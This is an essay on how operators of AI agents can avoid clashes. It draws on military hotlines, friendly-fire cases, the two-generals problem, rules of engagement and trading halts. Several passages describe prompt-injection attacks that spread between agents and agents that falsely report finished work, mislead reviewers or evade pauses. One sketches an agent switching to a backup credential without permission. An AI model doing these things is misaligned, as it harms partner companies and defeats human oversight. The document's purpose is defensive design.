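On 17 September 2016 coalition aircraft attacked a camp near the Syrian city of Deir ez-Zor, believing that ISIS held it. The men there were probably fighting for the Syrian government, which Russia supported. The coalition had taken the unusual step of telling Russia about the attack beforehand, because it had not operated in that area before and was sending many aircraft. But according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Mistaken Targeting, Communication Delays Caused Strike on Syrian Forces*, the operator on the phone said the target was nine kilometres south of the airfield, when it was actually nine kilometres south of the city.

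A Russian officer called as soon as the bombs began to fall, but he would speak only to his usual American contact, who was not available. U.S. Air Forces Central Command's *U.S Air Forces Central Command completes Dayr Az Zawr investigation* (2016) puts the resulting delay at 27 minutes. The coalition stopped as soon as it got the message, but by then its aircraft had dropped 34 guided bombs. According to Ynet, the chief investigator told reporters that nearly half of the strikes might not have happened without the delay. He could confirm 15 deaths from aerial images, while the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights reported 84, as Pellerin notes in *U.S. Air Forces Central Command Completes Dayr Az Zawr Investigation*.

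It was unclear at first why Russia had not objected before the attack. One plausible reason is that the notice gave the wrong location, where Russia may have known of no Syrian troops. In *Human Error Blamed in Deadly US Strike on Syrian Troops* (2016), the investigator says the faulty notice still gave Russia the chance to call back with the information that stopped the attack.

The Americans afterwards changed how they used the hotline so that urgent information would go to whoever was available. Operators of agents should adopt the same rule from the start. Anyone on duty at operator A must be able to take a message from operator B and stop A's agent, and B's staff must know they don't need to wait for a familiar contact.

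### A late warning and a lost aircraft

Israel had its own hotline to the Russian forces in Syria, set up in 2015. On 17 September 2018 Israeli jets bombed a facility in Latakia that, according to Israel, held weapons equipment bound for Hezbollah. Syrian air defences fired back and hit a Russian Il-20 surveillance aircraft, killing all 15 people on board. Israel and Russia agree that Israel called beforehand and that the missile was Syrian, but they disagree about most other aspects of the incident.

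| Point in dispute | Russian account | Israeli account |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the warning | A minute or less | "Much more than one minute" |
| Content of the warning | It named the north of Syria, but the target was in the west | The call followed the agreed procedure |
| Position of the Israeli jets when the missile hit | Near the Il-20, using it as cover | Already back in Israeli airspace |
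| Responsibility | The Israeli air force | Reckless Syrian fire |

AFP's *Russia Slams Israeli 'Adventurism' for downing of its Military Plane over Syria* (2018) gives the Russian timings, and *Russia blames Israel 'entirely' for plane shot down over Syria* (Linn, Shoval and Kahana, 2018) gives the Israeli reply about the length of the warning. The Moscow Times (2018) reported the Israeli military's statement that Syrian crews "did not bother" to check for Russian aircraft. Israel brought recordings of the calls with it to Moscow, but outsiders cannot judge between the two accounts without hearing the recordings.

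Russia's own timings suggest that the wrong location did more harm than the short notice. Israel called at 18:39 universal time, and by the Russian account the Israeli jet approached the Il-20 at 18:59, shortly before the missile hit. At 600 km/h, the Il-20 could have flown about 200 km in those 20 minutes, compared with only 10 km in one minute. Russian controllers had ordered it back to base because they thought the strikes would be in the north, where the plane was working. The base was near Latakia, so the order sent it towards the Syrian missiles.

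Romeo Squared (2018) reports that, according to Russian officials, the Israeli officer had confused the Russian words for north and west. It also reports the claim that Russia had sent 310 notices over the line and Israel only 25, usually when its aircraft were already attacking.

Another problem was that the hotline linked Israel with Russia, not with the Syrian missile crew that fired. Russia would have had to pass any warning on to Syria, the country Israel was about to bomb. Israel therefore had a reason to call late, since an early call might have warned the target. B faces the same dilemma if it suspects that an intruder is reading A's messages, because telling A that it plans to isolate a server might also warn the intruder.

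After the accident, an Israeli officer promised to make the line more efficient. In early 2024, a Russian envoy complained that Israel now gave notice only after its strikes, according to TASS's *Israel stopped notifying Russia about strikes on Syria*. Notice given after a strike can help explain what happened, but it comes too late to prevent an accident.

### Aid groups that announce where they are

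Aid groups depend on notification more than any army does. They give their positions to the warring parties so that nobody attacks them by mistake. They cannot defend themselves or control what happens to the information once they send it.

In September 2015 the Taliban captured the Afghan city of Kunduz, where the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) ran a hospital. On 29 September MSF emailed the hospital's coordinates to the US Defense Department and the US Army in Kabul, among others. Both confirmed receipt and said they had passed the coordinates on, according to MSF's internal review (2015). Four days later an American AC-130 gunship attacked the hospital. MSF reported 42 deaths.

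CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* confirms that the coordinates were correct and that the hospital was in the database of places American forces must not attack. But the aircrew had no ready access to that database. They had taken off an hour early with little more than a radio frequency, a call sign and rough coordinates, expecting to receive the rest by satellite. Then the aircraft's data link failed, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Lessons Learned Vignette*.

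The crew was looking for a Taliban-controlled building about 400 metres from the hospital, but chose the hospital because it matched the description. One minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to its headquarters. *Human Error Mostly to Blame for Deadly Hospital Attack*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that headquarters had the no-strike list but did not compare the coordinates with it, so nobody there realised that the hospital was listed.

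The gunship opened fire at about 02:08. MSF started calling at 02:19, but the officials it reached did not know who was attacking. At 02:52 an officer at the NATO headquarters replied to MSF, "I still do not know what happened". CENTCOM states that the ground commander stopped the attack at about 02:38, while MSF's staff say it ended between 03:00 and 03:15. The attack therefore continued for either 19 minutes or more than 40 minutes after MSF's first call.

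American forces later loaded the list of protected sites onto their aircraft before take-off and gave MSF a direct contact at the command centre, according to CENTCOM (2016). The first change matters more, because a crew that already has the list does not depend on a working data link or an alert colleague.

On 1 April 2024, Israeli drones hit three cars of the food charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza, one after another within minutes, and killed seven aid workers. The charity had agreed the convoy's movements with the Israeli army. The army's inquiry found that its soldiers had seen a gunman with the aid trucks and later mistook the cars for militants' vehicles. The details of the agreed plan had not reached the people who directed the strikes. The cars had the charity's logo on their roofs, but the logo was not visible on the drone's camera at night.

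In both Gaza and Kunduz, the army's liaison office had information that the people with the weapons lacked. A confirmation from an office is therefore weak evidence that the people or agents who act have the information. In the cloud account, B could thank A for its notice, file it in a support mailbox and still have an agent that disables A's credential. The confirmation should come from the software that controls what B's agent may do, and only after that software has applied the notice.

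### Why the last message is always in doubt

Messages between two operators may be lost even if both have perfect internal procedures. Computer scientists study this through the coordinated attack problem, in which two generals are camped on opposite hills with an enemy in the valley between them. The generals will win if they attack together, but either will lose if he attacks alone. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture.

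The first general sends a messenger to propose an attack at dawn. He will not attack until he knows that the message arrived, so the second general sends a confirmation. The second general does not know whether the confirmation arrived, and if it did not, the first will not attack. If the first general acknowledges the confirmation, he does not know whether his acknowledgment arrived.

Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses explained the obstacle in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990). A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge of the plan, and Halpern and Moses proved that no number of messages can create that knowledge if every message might get lost.

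A short argument shows why the generals cannot succeed:

1. Suppose that some exchange of messages guarantees a joint attack, and take the one with the fewest messages.
2. The enemy may capture the last messenger. The sender cannot tell, so he attacks in either case.
3. The receiver must then attack even without the last message, or the guarantee fails.
4. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and a shorter exchange would have been enough. But step 1 already took the shortest.

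This argument rules out every exchange that contains a message, and without messages the generals would have no plan. Halpern and Moses showed that common knowledge cannot be reached even if every message arrives, as long as nobody can be sure exactly how long delivery takes.

Confidence can still grow quickly. Suppose the line between A and B loses 10% of messages at random, and B confirms every copy of a notice it receives. If A sends *n* copies, the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.1<sup>*n*</sup>. A gets a confirmation for a given copy only if both the notice and the reply arrive, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the chance that A receives no confirmation is 0.19<sup>*n*</sup>.

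| Copies sent | Chance that B gets at least one | Chance that A hears nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 19% |
| 2 | 99% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.7% |
| 6 | 99.9999% | 0.005% |

The second column never reaches 100%. The third helps A interpret silence. If A has sent one copy and heard nothing, there is still a 47% chance (0.09/0.19) that B has it. After three unanswered copies, A should suspect that the line or B's system is down, because three losses in a row would be rare on a working line. If either is down, sending more copies will not help.

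Operators rarely need to act at the same moment. One only has to stay away while the other works, and a time limit makes that possible. Suppose A sends B a notice and starts only after it receives B's confirmation, in which B promises to leave ten servers alone until 01:30, whatever else it hears. If the notice gets lost, A does not start. If the confirmation gets lost, A waits and B stays away unnecessarily until 01:30. Either loss causes delay but not a clash. The operators need synchronized clocks and a minute's margin at each end of the period.

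This arrangement fails if A's work cannot wait for an answer. A then needs a safe default (a cautious way to proceed without one), and B has to know that default in advance.

### What agent protocols leave open

Software companies have already standardised much of how agents exchange messages. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a program can get a list of the tools a service offers, with a description of each, and call them in a standard format. With Agent2Agent (A2A), an agent publishes a card that lists its skills, address and login method. Other agents can send it a task and track it through fixed states such as working, needing input, completed or failed.

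A and B could exchange notices over A2A without writing a new protocol. They would still have to agree on which agent has priority, how long a promise lasts and what to do if no answer comes. The protocol also does not verify reports, so an agent may mark its own task as completed too early.

Even honest agents can misunderstand each other when they use the same form. Reid and colleagues warn that a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" can mean different things in practice at two companies. They call this a silent failure, because each agent acts on its own reading and sees nothing wrong. For example, B's agent might report server 4 as "isolated", meaning that it is running but cannot reach the internet. A's agent might take "isolated" to mean out of service, delete the server and build a new one, which would destroy B's evidence.

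Reid and colleagues recommend that operators define such words in their agreement and that the platform enforce a common message format. The definitions matter more, as the authors imply when they note that an enforced format does not settle meaning. A format check would have accepted "north" in the Il-20 case because it is a valid direction. Similarly, software can check that a deadline is a valid date, but not whether work has to begin or end by then.

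Repeating a message back also catches only some errors. Pilots read an instruction back so that the controller can check whether they understood it. But if the American operator in 2016 believed the target was south of the airfield, the same words repeated back would have sounded right to him. A reply is safer if the receiver adds information it looked up itself. If A sends the identifiers of ten servers, B's software can reply with their current names and owners, and A can check whether they are the servers it meant.

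### False statements and hidden instructions

Some messages are untrue. An agent may claim to have finished a job that it abandoned, or exaggerate how urgently it needs a shared resource. Reid and colleagues also describe agents that build up trust over many dealings and betray it when the most is at stake. Their proposed remedies include records of past conduct and cryptographic proofs that confirm a claim without revealing the details. For example, a buyer could prove that it has enough money without disclosing its bank balance.

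In the cloud account, B can check most claims against the provider's log. B should also limit what a notice can achieve. A maintenance notice can explain why A's credential appears on ten servers at night, but it should not give that credential any new rights, because an intruder with A's key could send the same notice.

Messages can also contain instructions. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the text it is reading as one stream of words, and may follow a command that an outsider put in the text. A message from A's agent might include a line telling B's agent to switch off an alarm and forward the line to every agent it works with. Reid and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Lee and Tiwari that calls this self-copying attack "prompt infection". Each affected company may notice only a small oddity, such as one unexpected request.

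Such attacks already occur on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where researchers found 506 attempts to plant instructions within 72 hours. The site also had a flaw that let anyone edit existing posts without logging in, so a post could change after an agent had checked it and found it harmless.

Operators can filter out suspicious text, or have one agent with no permissions read each message and pass on a paraphrase. Both measures help, but a filter misses attacks that its designers did not foresee, and a paraphrase may repeat a malicious request. Operators can also label all text with its origin so that investigators can trace an infection to its source. Narrow permissions are a stronger protection, because an agent without the ability to switch off an alarm cannot do so, however persuasive the message.

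An open channel therefore helps operators coordinate but also lets attacks pass between them, and each additional partner increases both effects. If A's agent exchanges free text with 30 operators, and each has a 1% chance of a compromised agent in a given month, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.99<sup>30</sup>, or 26%. A could close these channels, but it would then have to guess about every silent server again.

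The best compromise is to give agents and people different channels. Agents exchange short forms with fixed fields, which ordinary software checks before any model sees them. People talk freely, as the officers on the Syrian line did, because a form can't cover every unexpected situation. People can be deceived too, so they should call only numbers from the customer's registry, never one sent in a message.

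A phone call is too slow to prevent most first mistakes, because B's agent can disable a credential in a second and a call takes minutes even if someone answers at once. The form therefore has to prevent these mistakes, and the call is for stopping any that still happen.

### A notice from A to B

A's notice can be short. It partly overlaps with a claim in the customer's index, but it goes directly to B, so it also works when the index is down or the servers belong to someone else.

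| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Who | A's update agent, under its name in the registry, with its signature |
| What | Log in as administrator, install a security update, restart |
| Where | Ten servers, each with the provider's permanent identifier |
| Until when | 00:55 to 01:30 universal time; the notice then lapses |
| Whom to call | The engineer on duty at A, through the number in the registry |
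| What silence means | If B has not confirmed by 00:55, A will update one server at a time. If A does not answer a call within two minutes, B may isolate the server in question |

The last part covers silence from either company, because either may be unreachable. It has no space for comments, so if A needs to explain something unusual, its engineer can call B's analyst.

When the notice arrives, B's software checks the signature and the fields, looks up the ten servers, and adds the period to the rules that B's agent must consult before disabling a credential. It sends the confirmation only after completing these steps.

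On the night of the update, A's agent sends the notice at 00:50:00, gets no reply, and sends it again ten seconds later. B's software replies with the names of the ten servers and rejects the notice because one of them is where B stores its evidence. An identifier on A's list has a wrong digit. The engineer at A corrects it, and B confirms the new notice at 00:54.

At 01:12 customer data starts to leave server 6 for an unknown address. B's agent blocks that connection, leaves A's credential alone and alerts B's analyst, who calls A. The analyst's usual contact is asleep, but the engineer on duty answers and sees that the transfer is unrelated to the update. She stops A's agent from working on server 6, and B isolates the server. If she had not answered, B would have isolated it at 01:14 anyway, and A's agent could have inferred the reason from its own notice.

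## Limiting one's own agents when others do not cooperate

Some operators will never publish a claim or reply to a notice, and a phone call helps only if someone answers. An operator can still limit what its own agents may do. Air defence crews work under similar limits because they often have to act before anyone can tell them whose aircraft is approaching.

### Hold, tight and free

US forces control their air defences with three standing orders:

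- Under "weapons hold", a crew may fire only in self-defence or when a higher authority orders it.
- Under "weapons tight", the normal status, it may fire only at targets it has identified as hostile.
- Under "weapons free", it may fire at any target it has not positively identified as friendly.

Suppose a crew meets 1,000 aircraft, of which 50 are hostile. It identifies 30 of the hostile ones correctly and mistakes 10 friends for enemies. It cannot identify the other 20 enemies or another 85 friends. Of the 40 aircraft it considers hostile, 12 seem to be attacking the crew itself, and 2 of those are friends. If every shot hits, the orders lead to these errors:

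| Order | Friends hit | Enemies missed |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 2 | 40 |
| Tight | 10 | 20 |
| Free | 95 | 0 |

The best order depends on how bad each error is. Going from tight to free stops 20 more enemies but hits 85 more friends, so free is better only if missing an enemy is more than 4.25 times as bad as hitting a friend. Tight is better than hold if missing an enemy is more than 0.4 times as bad as hitting a friend.

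A commander can apply different orders to different weapons, threats and areas at the same time. Individual crews usually decide whether to shoot at a ballistic missile, while a more senior commander decides about aircraft, because a missile leaves less time and is much less likely to be friendly. An operator could divide decisions the same way. Its agent could act alone against a program that is encrypting every file on a server, which no legitimate agent would do, and leave suspicious administrator logins to a person. The division fails if the system misclassifies what it detects, as Patriot did when it mistook a Tornado jet for a missile.

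Restrictive orders can also put the crew at risk. *Weapon Postures & ROE*, a US Navy training slide, recommends restrictive settings in most conditions to prevent accidental firing, but warns that they may make it harder for a ship to defend itself. In that case, the captain has to raise the ship's readiness and tell a superior.

The exception for self-defence can undo the whole order. Controllers had told the pilot at Tarnak Farm to hold fire, but he declared self-defence and dropped his bomb. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) says that self-defence may or may not include defending others, so commanders have to specify which in their instructions. The same ambiguity applies to B's agent, because its job is to defend the customer's servers. B could define self-defence as protecting B's own tools and saved evidence, and let the agent invoke it only for actions that expire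 automatically.

### A level for each action

Unlike a missile crew that has fired a shot, an agent can reverse many of its actions, so B can set a separate level for each action.

Let *p* be the probability that a contact is hostile, *E* the loss if an attack continues, and *F* the loss if the agent acts against a legitimate party. Acting is better than waiting when *pE* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means:

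*p* > *F* / (*E* + *F*)

Suppose an attack would cost the customer $10,000 and any of the following actions would stop it. The costs are invented.

| Action | Cost if the target is legitimate | Probability of an attack needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Block one connection for ten minutes | $100 | 1% |
| Isolate a server for an hour | $2,000 | 17% |
| Disable an administrator credential during an update | $20,000 | 67% |
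| Delete a server that has no copy | $1,000,000 | 99% |

In the earlier example where only 10% of legitimate agents signed their requests, an unsigned contact had a 5.5% chance of being hostile. That would justify a short block but none of the other actions. If a mild action would work as well as a harsh one to stop the attack, the agent should always choose the mild one.

B will know the real costs only roughly, so it is easier to turn the calculation into fixed levels:

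| Action by B's agent | Level | When the agent may take it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert an analyst or copy a log | No limit | Always |
| Slow or block a connection for ten minutes | Free | Against anyone without a verified identity, and against anyone if there is evidence of an attack |
| Isolate up to two servers | Tight | Only with evidence that the agent's own actions could not have produced |
| Disable a credential that is not in the customer's registry | Tight | As for isolating a server |
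| Disable a credential that is in the registry | Hold | Only when an analyst orders it |
| Delete or rebuild a server | Hold | Only when the customer orders it |

Suppose A has refused to register its agent, publish claims or send notices. B's agent sees an unidentified party log in to forty servers, but has no other evidence of an attack. It limits the data these sessions can send out of the account to 1 MB a second in total, and alerts an analyst. If an intruder could otherwise copy 100 MB a second, the customer loses at most 300 MB during a five-minute wait for the analyst, instead of 30 GB. If the logins belong to A's update, A will hardly notice the limit, because an update mostly brings data in.

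An alarm should not loosen these levels automatically. American air defences have a separate scale of warnings, from white to red, and a red warning does not by itself change what a crew may shoot at. Likewise, if another of B's customers reports an attack, an analyst should decide whether to give the agent more freedom, and for how long. The agent's level should return to "tight" when that time is up. If it instead continued under its last orders, as an air defence crew does when it loses all communications, it could remain on "free" for days after an attack.

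### Caps on rate, spending and reach

An agent that makes one wrong decision may repeat it thousands of times. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend hard limits on how fast an agent acts, how many resources it uses in total and how often it calls its tools. The limits should also cover groups of agents working on one task. Otherwise an agent capped at 10 requests a second could start 30 helpers, each with its own cap of 10, which together could send another 300 requests a second.

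The software around the model should count the actions and refuse any that exceed the cap, because the model may not follow an instruction in its prompt. If B's agent wrongly disables one credential a second and nobody notices for ten minutes, 600 people and programs lose access, compared with two under a cap of two an hour.

Choosing the cap is difficult, as Reid and colleagues acknowledge. B could set it slightly above the agent's busiest hour in the past three months, but an attacker who steals fifty credentials at once would quickly use it up. When the agent reaches the cap, the software should call someone who can raise it.

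Limits on reach restrict whom the agent deals with and how much it can lose. Reid and colleagues suggest a written policy that states which outside agents it may deal with, how much it may put at stake, what checks it must make first, and when it must withdraw. For example, A's agent might spend up to $50 with an unknown seller of computing time and $1,000 with one whose operator it has verified. A also needs a cap on total spending with unknown sellers, because one seller could otherwise take $5,000 by using a hundred names.

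An agent can also give away information. It can keep a separate working memory for each outside party, so that one customer's details do not end up in a message to another. Placeholders are safer still, because the agent never sees the real values and so cannot reveal them. It writes "customer number" where the number belongs, and a separate program fills in the value if the recipient is entitled to it.

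### Delays and stages

An operator can require a person to approve actions that are hard or impossible to reverse, but it should not require approval for every action. If an agent asks for approval 300 times a day and each request takes two minutes to check, the checks take ten hours, and the person will soon start approving requests without reading them.

A delay can make a permanent action reversible for a while. Instead of deleting a server, A's agent can switch it off and keep its disk for seven days. Li and colleagues describe a conflict in which one agent's repeated deletion requests destroy another's replacement server. With such a delay, the owner could restore that server. A can add the delay without anyone's consent, but the right to cancel a deal with another company has to be in their agreement.

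Staging limits the damage when something goes wrong. A's agent could update one server, then 4, then 10 and finally 25, with a ten-minute check after each of the first three stages. The checks add half an hour, but if B's agent mistakes the first login for an attack, it interrupts the update of one server instead of 40.

The check has to cover signs of another party as well as faults in the update. If the credential stops working or someone has isolated the server, A's agent should stop and ask its own engineer. It should never switch to a backup credential without permission. That rule alone would have ended the original conflict after one move, even if B had changed nothing.

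### Where restraint by one operator is not enough

These limits work well against harm that an operator's own agent does directly. If B's agent cannot delete servers, it will not delete A's server by mistake, whatever A does. The limits work less well against harm that depends on the combined behaviour of many agents.

Suppose twenty operators use a service built for 100 requests a second, and each limits its agents to a combined 10. Together they can still send 200. Each would need a limit of 5, but an operator may not know how many others there are, and if another operator joined, even that limit would be too high.

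When some operators limit their agents, the operators that don't can also benefit. Suppose all twenty operators send 10 requests a second each and the service answers a random half, so each operator gets 5 answers a second. If ten of them cut their rate to 5, the total falls to 150 and the service answers two-thirds of all requests. The careful operators then get 3.3 answers a second, a third fewer than before, while the others get 6.7. The service is still overloaded. Reid and colleagues warn that agents may respond to overuse by taking more themselves.

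Careful operators can also lose business to less careful ones. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, explains that thorough safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, and that customers who cannot see the difference in safety choose the cheaper agent. The paper suggests safety certificates for which customers would pay more, but acknowledges that the costs and risks of complex tasks are often hard to estimate in advance.

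B has this problem if a competitor's agent disables every suspicious credential. The competitor will miss fewer intruders, and the updates it breaks may look like someone else's failures. B could report both its missed intruders and its broken updates to the customer, and ask its competitors for the same figures.

### Who can stop somebody else's agents

The party that runs a shared service can limit everyone who uses it. It can cap each of the twenty operators at 5 requests a second, or charge more when demand is high. Reid and colleagues propose automatic responses that strengthen as use increases, from slowing requests to pausing the whole system. Resource owners and platforms can also shut an agent out of their own systems, though they cannot stop it from running elsewhere.

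Stock exchanges have the longest public record of such pauses. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell faster than ever before. That June, the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved a trial of automatic trading halts for individual shares, according to its *Investor Bulletin*.

*How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) explains that if a share's price moved by more than 10% within five minutes, every US exchange stopped trading it for five minutes. Traders could still place and cancel orders, but the exchanges did not carry them out. From April 2013, this rule was gradually replaced by one that pauses trading when the price moves more than 5% away from its average over the previous five minutes.

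### Did the trading halts help?

Hautsch and Horvath studied 1,513 pauses on the Nasdaq exchange between June 2010 and June 2014, and compared them with similar price movements before the rule existed. The pauses tended to break a rise or fall in price. Traders became more willing to bet against the trend, even before a pause began, because they knew the rule would protect them if the price kept moving. But prices fluctuated more before the pause and for up to thirty minutes afterwards. The spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, also widened, which made trading more expensive.

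Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, reached a more favourable conclusion about pauses in Tokyo. They used the fact that the exchange sets the limits in yen instead of percentages. A limit of 30 yen is 3% of a 1,000-yen share price but only 2% of a 1,500-yen price, so some shares are more likely to trigger a pause for a reason that has little to do with their volatility. Among the 500 largest companies, pauses reduced later price swings and narrowed the spread. They helped less when a volatile share had recently fallen, especially if the whole market was falling too.

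Kasahara and Yamada object that the American comparison spans different periods, so other market changes may have affected the result. Their own method avoids this problem, but it measures only the effect of one pause in a market where everyone already expects pauses. It cannot detect how the rule itself changes behaviour, which was one of the main American findings. The pauses also differ, so both results could be correct. Most Tokyo pauses happen when the market opens in the morning, and they can end as soon as buyers and sellers agree on an acceptable price. American pauses last a fixed five minutes and mostly affect smaller companies.

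European evidence lies between the two. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) examined trading halts in a sample of 10,000 shares and other financial instruments during 2016. Prices fluctuated less after the halts, but spreads widened.

Brugler and Linton found that trading halts might not improve trading in the halted share, but did help stop trouble from spreading to other shares when the market was falling. When the market was rising, halts had the opposite effect.

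The United States also has market-wide halts, which begin when the S&P 500 share index falls by 7%. The MWCB Working Group, which reviewed the rule after it triggered halts in March 2020, concluded that they appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. The WFE, the exchanges' trade association, also found that conditions generally improved after a halt and that traders did not rush to trade before one. However, the WFE compared the market before and after each halt, and extreme conditions often ease without intervention, so the halts may not have caused the improvement.

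### Designing a halt for agents

Evidence from trading suggests that short automatic pauses can interrupt a runaway process but do not guarantee calm afterwards. A halt for agents would also face some problems that are familiar to exchanges and one that exchanges largely avoid.

A pause has to cover every place where the activity can continue. Clapham, Gomber and Panz write in *Coordination of Circuit Breakers?* that halts are a particular issue when trading is split between several venues. The American rule stops trade in a share on all exchanges at once, so traders can't avoid a halt by moving to another exchange. Agents might respond to a pause at one cloud provider by sending their requests to another, and no authority can pause them on every platform.

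The designers also have to decide how much to reveal. Reid and colleagues want the exact trigger to stay secret, so that agents cannot stay just below it or set it off on purpose. Yet Hautsch and Horvath found that traders helped steady prices because they knew a pause would come. An agent could also mistake an unexplained halt for an attack. A platform could publish what the halt does and how long it lasts, and keep only the threshold secret.

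An exchange can stop between two trades, but a provider that halts an agent may catch it halfway through a change. If the provider froze A's agent while it was installing a program, it could leave a server broken. The provider should therefore block new changes and let agents finish those they cannot safely interrupt. It should keep the index of claims open, as an exchange does with its list of orders, so that agents can revise their plans. B's agent also needs permission to keep blocking connections during an attack.

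In the cloud account, the customer could have the provider pause new changes for five minutes whenever an agent disables two administrator credentials within ten minutes. The original conflict would then have stopped when B's agent disabled A's backup credential, and both companies would have received a message before A's agent could make another change.

### Enclosed markets and untrusted strangers

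Tomašev and colleagues would build such controls into the places where agents meet. They are mainly concerned that a network of agents could together develop capabilities that no single agent has. They propose enclosed markets, separated from the open internet, in which agents trade services under fixed rules:

- Every agent has a permanent identity tied to a legal owner.
- An agent registers a role, such as data analyst, and the market gives it only the permissions that go with that role.
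- Information enters through approved gateways, and people check important actions before they affect anything outside.
- An agent that overloads a shared resource pays for the burden. For example, it pays a higher fee for adding text to a database that mostly repeats what is already there.
- An agent leaves a deposit before it takes on a risky task, and loses it if an independent reviewer finds malice or negligence.
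- Automatic halts range from slowing one agent to pausing all activity that is not essential.

This would restore much of a shared control plane, and it could solve the problem of the twenty operators. But someone has to run the market and persuade operators to join. The deposits also have to be large. If cheating earns $10,000 and the reviewer catches half of all cases, the deposit must exceed $20,000 to deter it, assuming cheaters who are caught keep the $10,000. Small firms may not be able to afford that.

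The paper also describes a "leakage problem". Agents in a completely closed market can do little harm outside it, but they can do little useful work there either. Each opening that lets them act on the outside world is another route for harm. The human checks may also fail, because agents could send more requests than people can review, or could mislead the reviewers.

For open environments, where nobody runs such a market, Reid and colleagues recommend that operators distrust every outside agent, however cooperative it seems. An operator can do this immediately and without anyone else's permission. Its agent treats messages and the output of outside tools as information to check, never as instructions. The operator also keeps the stakes low until it has better evidence about the outside agent.

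However, the original fight over the update showed that distrust is a reason to refuse an unknown agent's requests, not to go "weapons free" and attack it. Distrust also doesn't help when a service is overloaded, because every agent using it may be honest.

An operator can distrust other agents and still join an enclosed market. Tomašev and colleagues also want each agent to have its own secure enclosure inside the market, and Reid and colleagues advise operators to prefer platforms with some governance. An operator should start with distrust, because it can adopt that alone, and join an enclosed market where a resource owner can run one.

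The customer's cloud account is already a small market of this kind. The customer decides who enters, and the provider can enforce its limits. But actions inside the account can still affect companies outside it, for example through the list of attackers that B shares with other companies. The customer could let B's agent block an address inside the account at once, but require one of B's analysts to check the address before the agent adds it to the shared list. If B's agent then mistook A's maintenance system for an attacker, A would lose access to one account for a few minutes instead of being cut off from all its customers.

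## Testing together and keeping procedures alike

B's limits on its own agent protect A only while B keeps them in force. Companies change their software, staff and habits, and other companies seldom hear about it. In northern Iraq in 1994, US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters whose crews were following different procedures, even though the two services had a common commander, written rules and a radar aircraft monitoring both.

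### Two Black Hawks over Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, an American-led coalition protected the Kurds by barring Iraqi aircraft from the north of the country. Fighters patrolled this no-fly zone, and Army Black Hawk helicopters carried officials to villages inside it. An AWACS, an aircraft with a powerful radar, tracked air traffic and directed coalition flights.

On 14 April 1994 two Black Hawks entered the zone, reported to the AWACS and landed at the town of Zakhu. Half an hour later they left for Irbil, deep in the zone, and reported that too. They carried 26 people, including American, British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish representatives. About an hour after the helicopters entered the zone, two F-15 fighters arrived to search it for hostile aircraft. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, lists many differences between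 the two flights.

| | Black Hawks | F-15s |
|---|---|---|
| Identification code (IFF Mode 1) | 42, the code for Turkey | 52, the code for the no-fly zone |
| Radio frequency | The one for flights to and from the zone | The one for the zone itself |
| Type of radio | No anti-jamming mode | An anti-jamming mode that the Black Hawks' radios lacked |
| Order of entry | Exempt from waiting for the fighters | Unaware of that exemption |
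| Flight schedule | Outline sent weekly, details too late for the next day's orders | Daily orders without the helicopters' flights |

The encounter then took only a few minutes:

1. The helicopters flew in among mountains and faded from the AWACS's radar. The symbol that marked them as helicopters disappeared from its screens.
2. The lead F-15 pilot detected a slow, low aircraft and queried it in Mode 1, without a valid reply. He reported it, and the AWACS answered that it had no radar contact there.
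3. He tried the encrypted Mode 4. The correct symbol appeared for a second, followed by four or five seconds of no reply.
4. He reported the contact again. An AWACS controller now saw radar returns at that spot but did not mention that they might be friendly.
5. Both fighters flew past for a look. The lead pilot took the Black Hawks for Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq flew. The Black Hawks had extra fuel tanks on their sides, which none of his training pictures showed.
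6. He asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman called "tally two", and later testified that he only meant he saw two helicopters. The lead pilot heard a confirmation.
7. The lead pilot told the AWACS that they were about to attack. Each fighter fired one missile, and everyone on the helicopters died.

An officer on the AWACS had the authority to stop the attack but gave no order. According to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), the pilots should have reported the unknown aircraft to him but did not. Their superiors had repeated that rule a week earlier, after other F-15 pilots at first ignored an order to break off an encounter. The AWACS crew was on its first day together and had done only one of its two required simulator sessions. The list of friendly aircraft in that session left out the Black Hawks. Two experienced instructors were on board to help, but one was on a break in the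 galley and the other was napping.

The head of the Air Force investigation blamed the missing IFF reply on the helicopters using the wrong code. GAO found that he was mistaken, based on a later analysis. It showed that the F-15s should have received a reply to some queries whatever code the helicopters used, and nobody has established why they did not.

### Drift, or rules that never fitted together

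In *Friendly Fire*, Snook (2000), a US Army officer, explains the case by "practical drift", the slow separation of practice from written procedure. Commanders write rules for when all the groups meet. On most days the groups work apart and following the rules takes time, so each group adapts them to its own work. Because nothing goes wrong, the adapted practice becomes normal. When the groups do meet, each expects the others to follow the original rules.

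The same could happen to A and B. Suppose they agree that A will file each claim five minutes before work starts and that B's agent will read the index every 30 seconds. A's engineers cut the notice to one minute because B always reads claims promptly. B's engineers lengthen the interval between reads to three minutes because A's claims always come early. Either change alone is harmless, but with both, A's work starts before B's agent has read the claim two times out of three.

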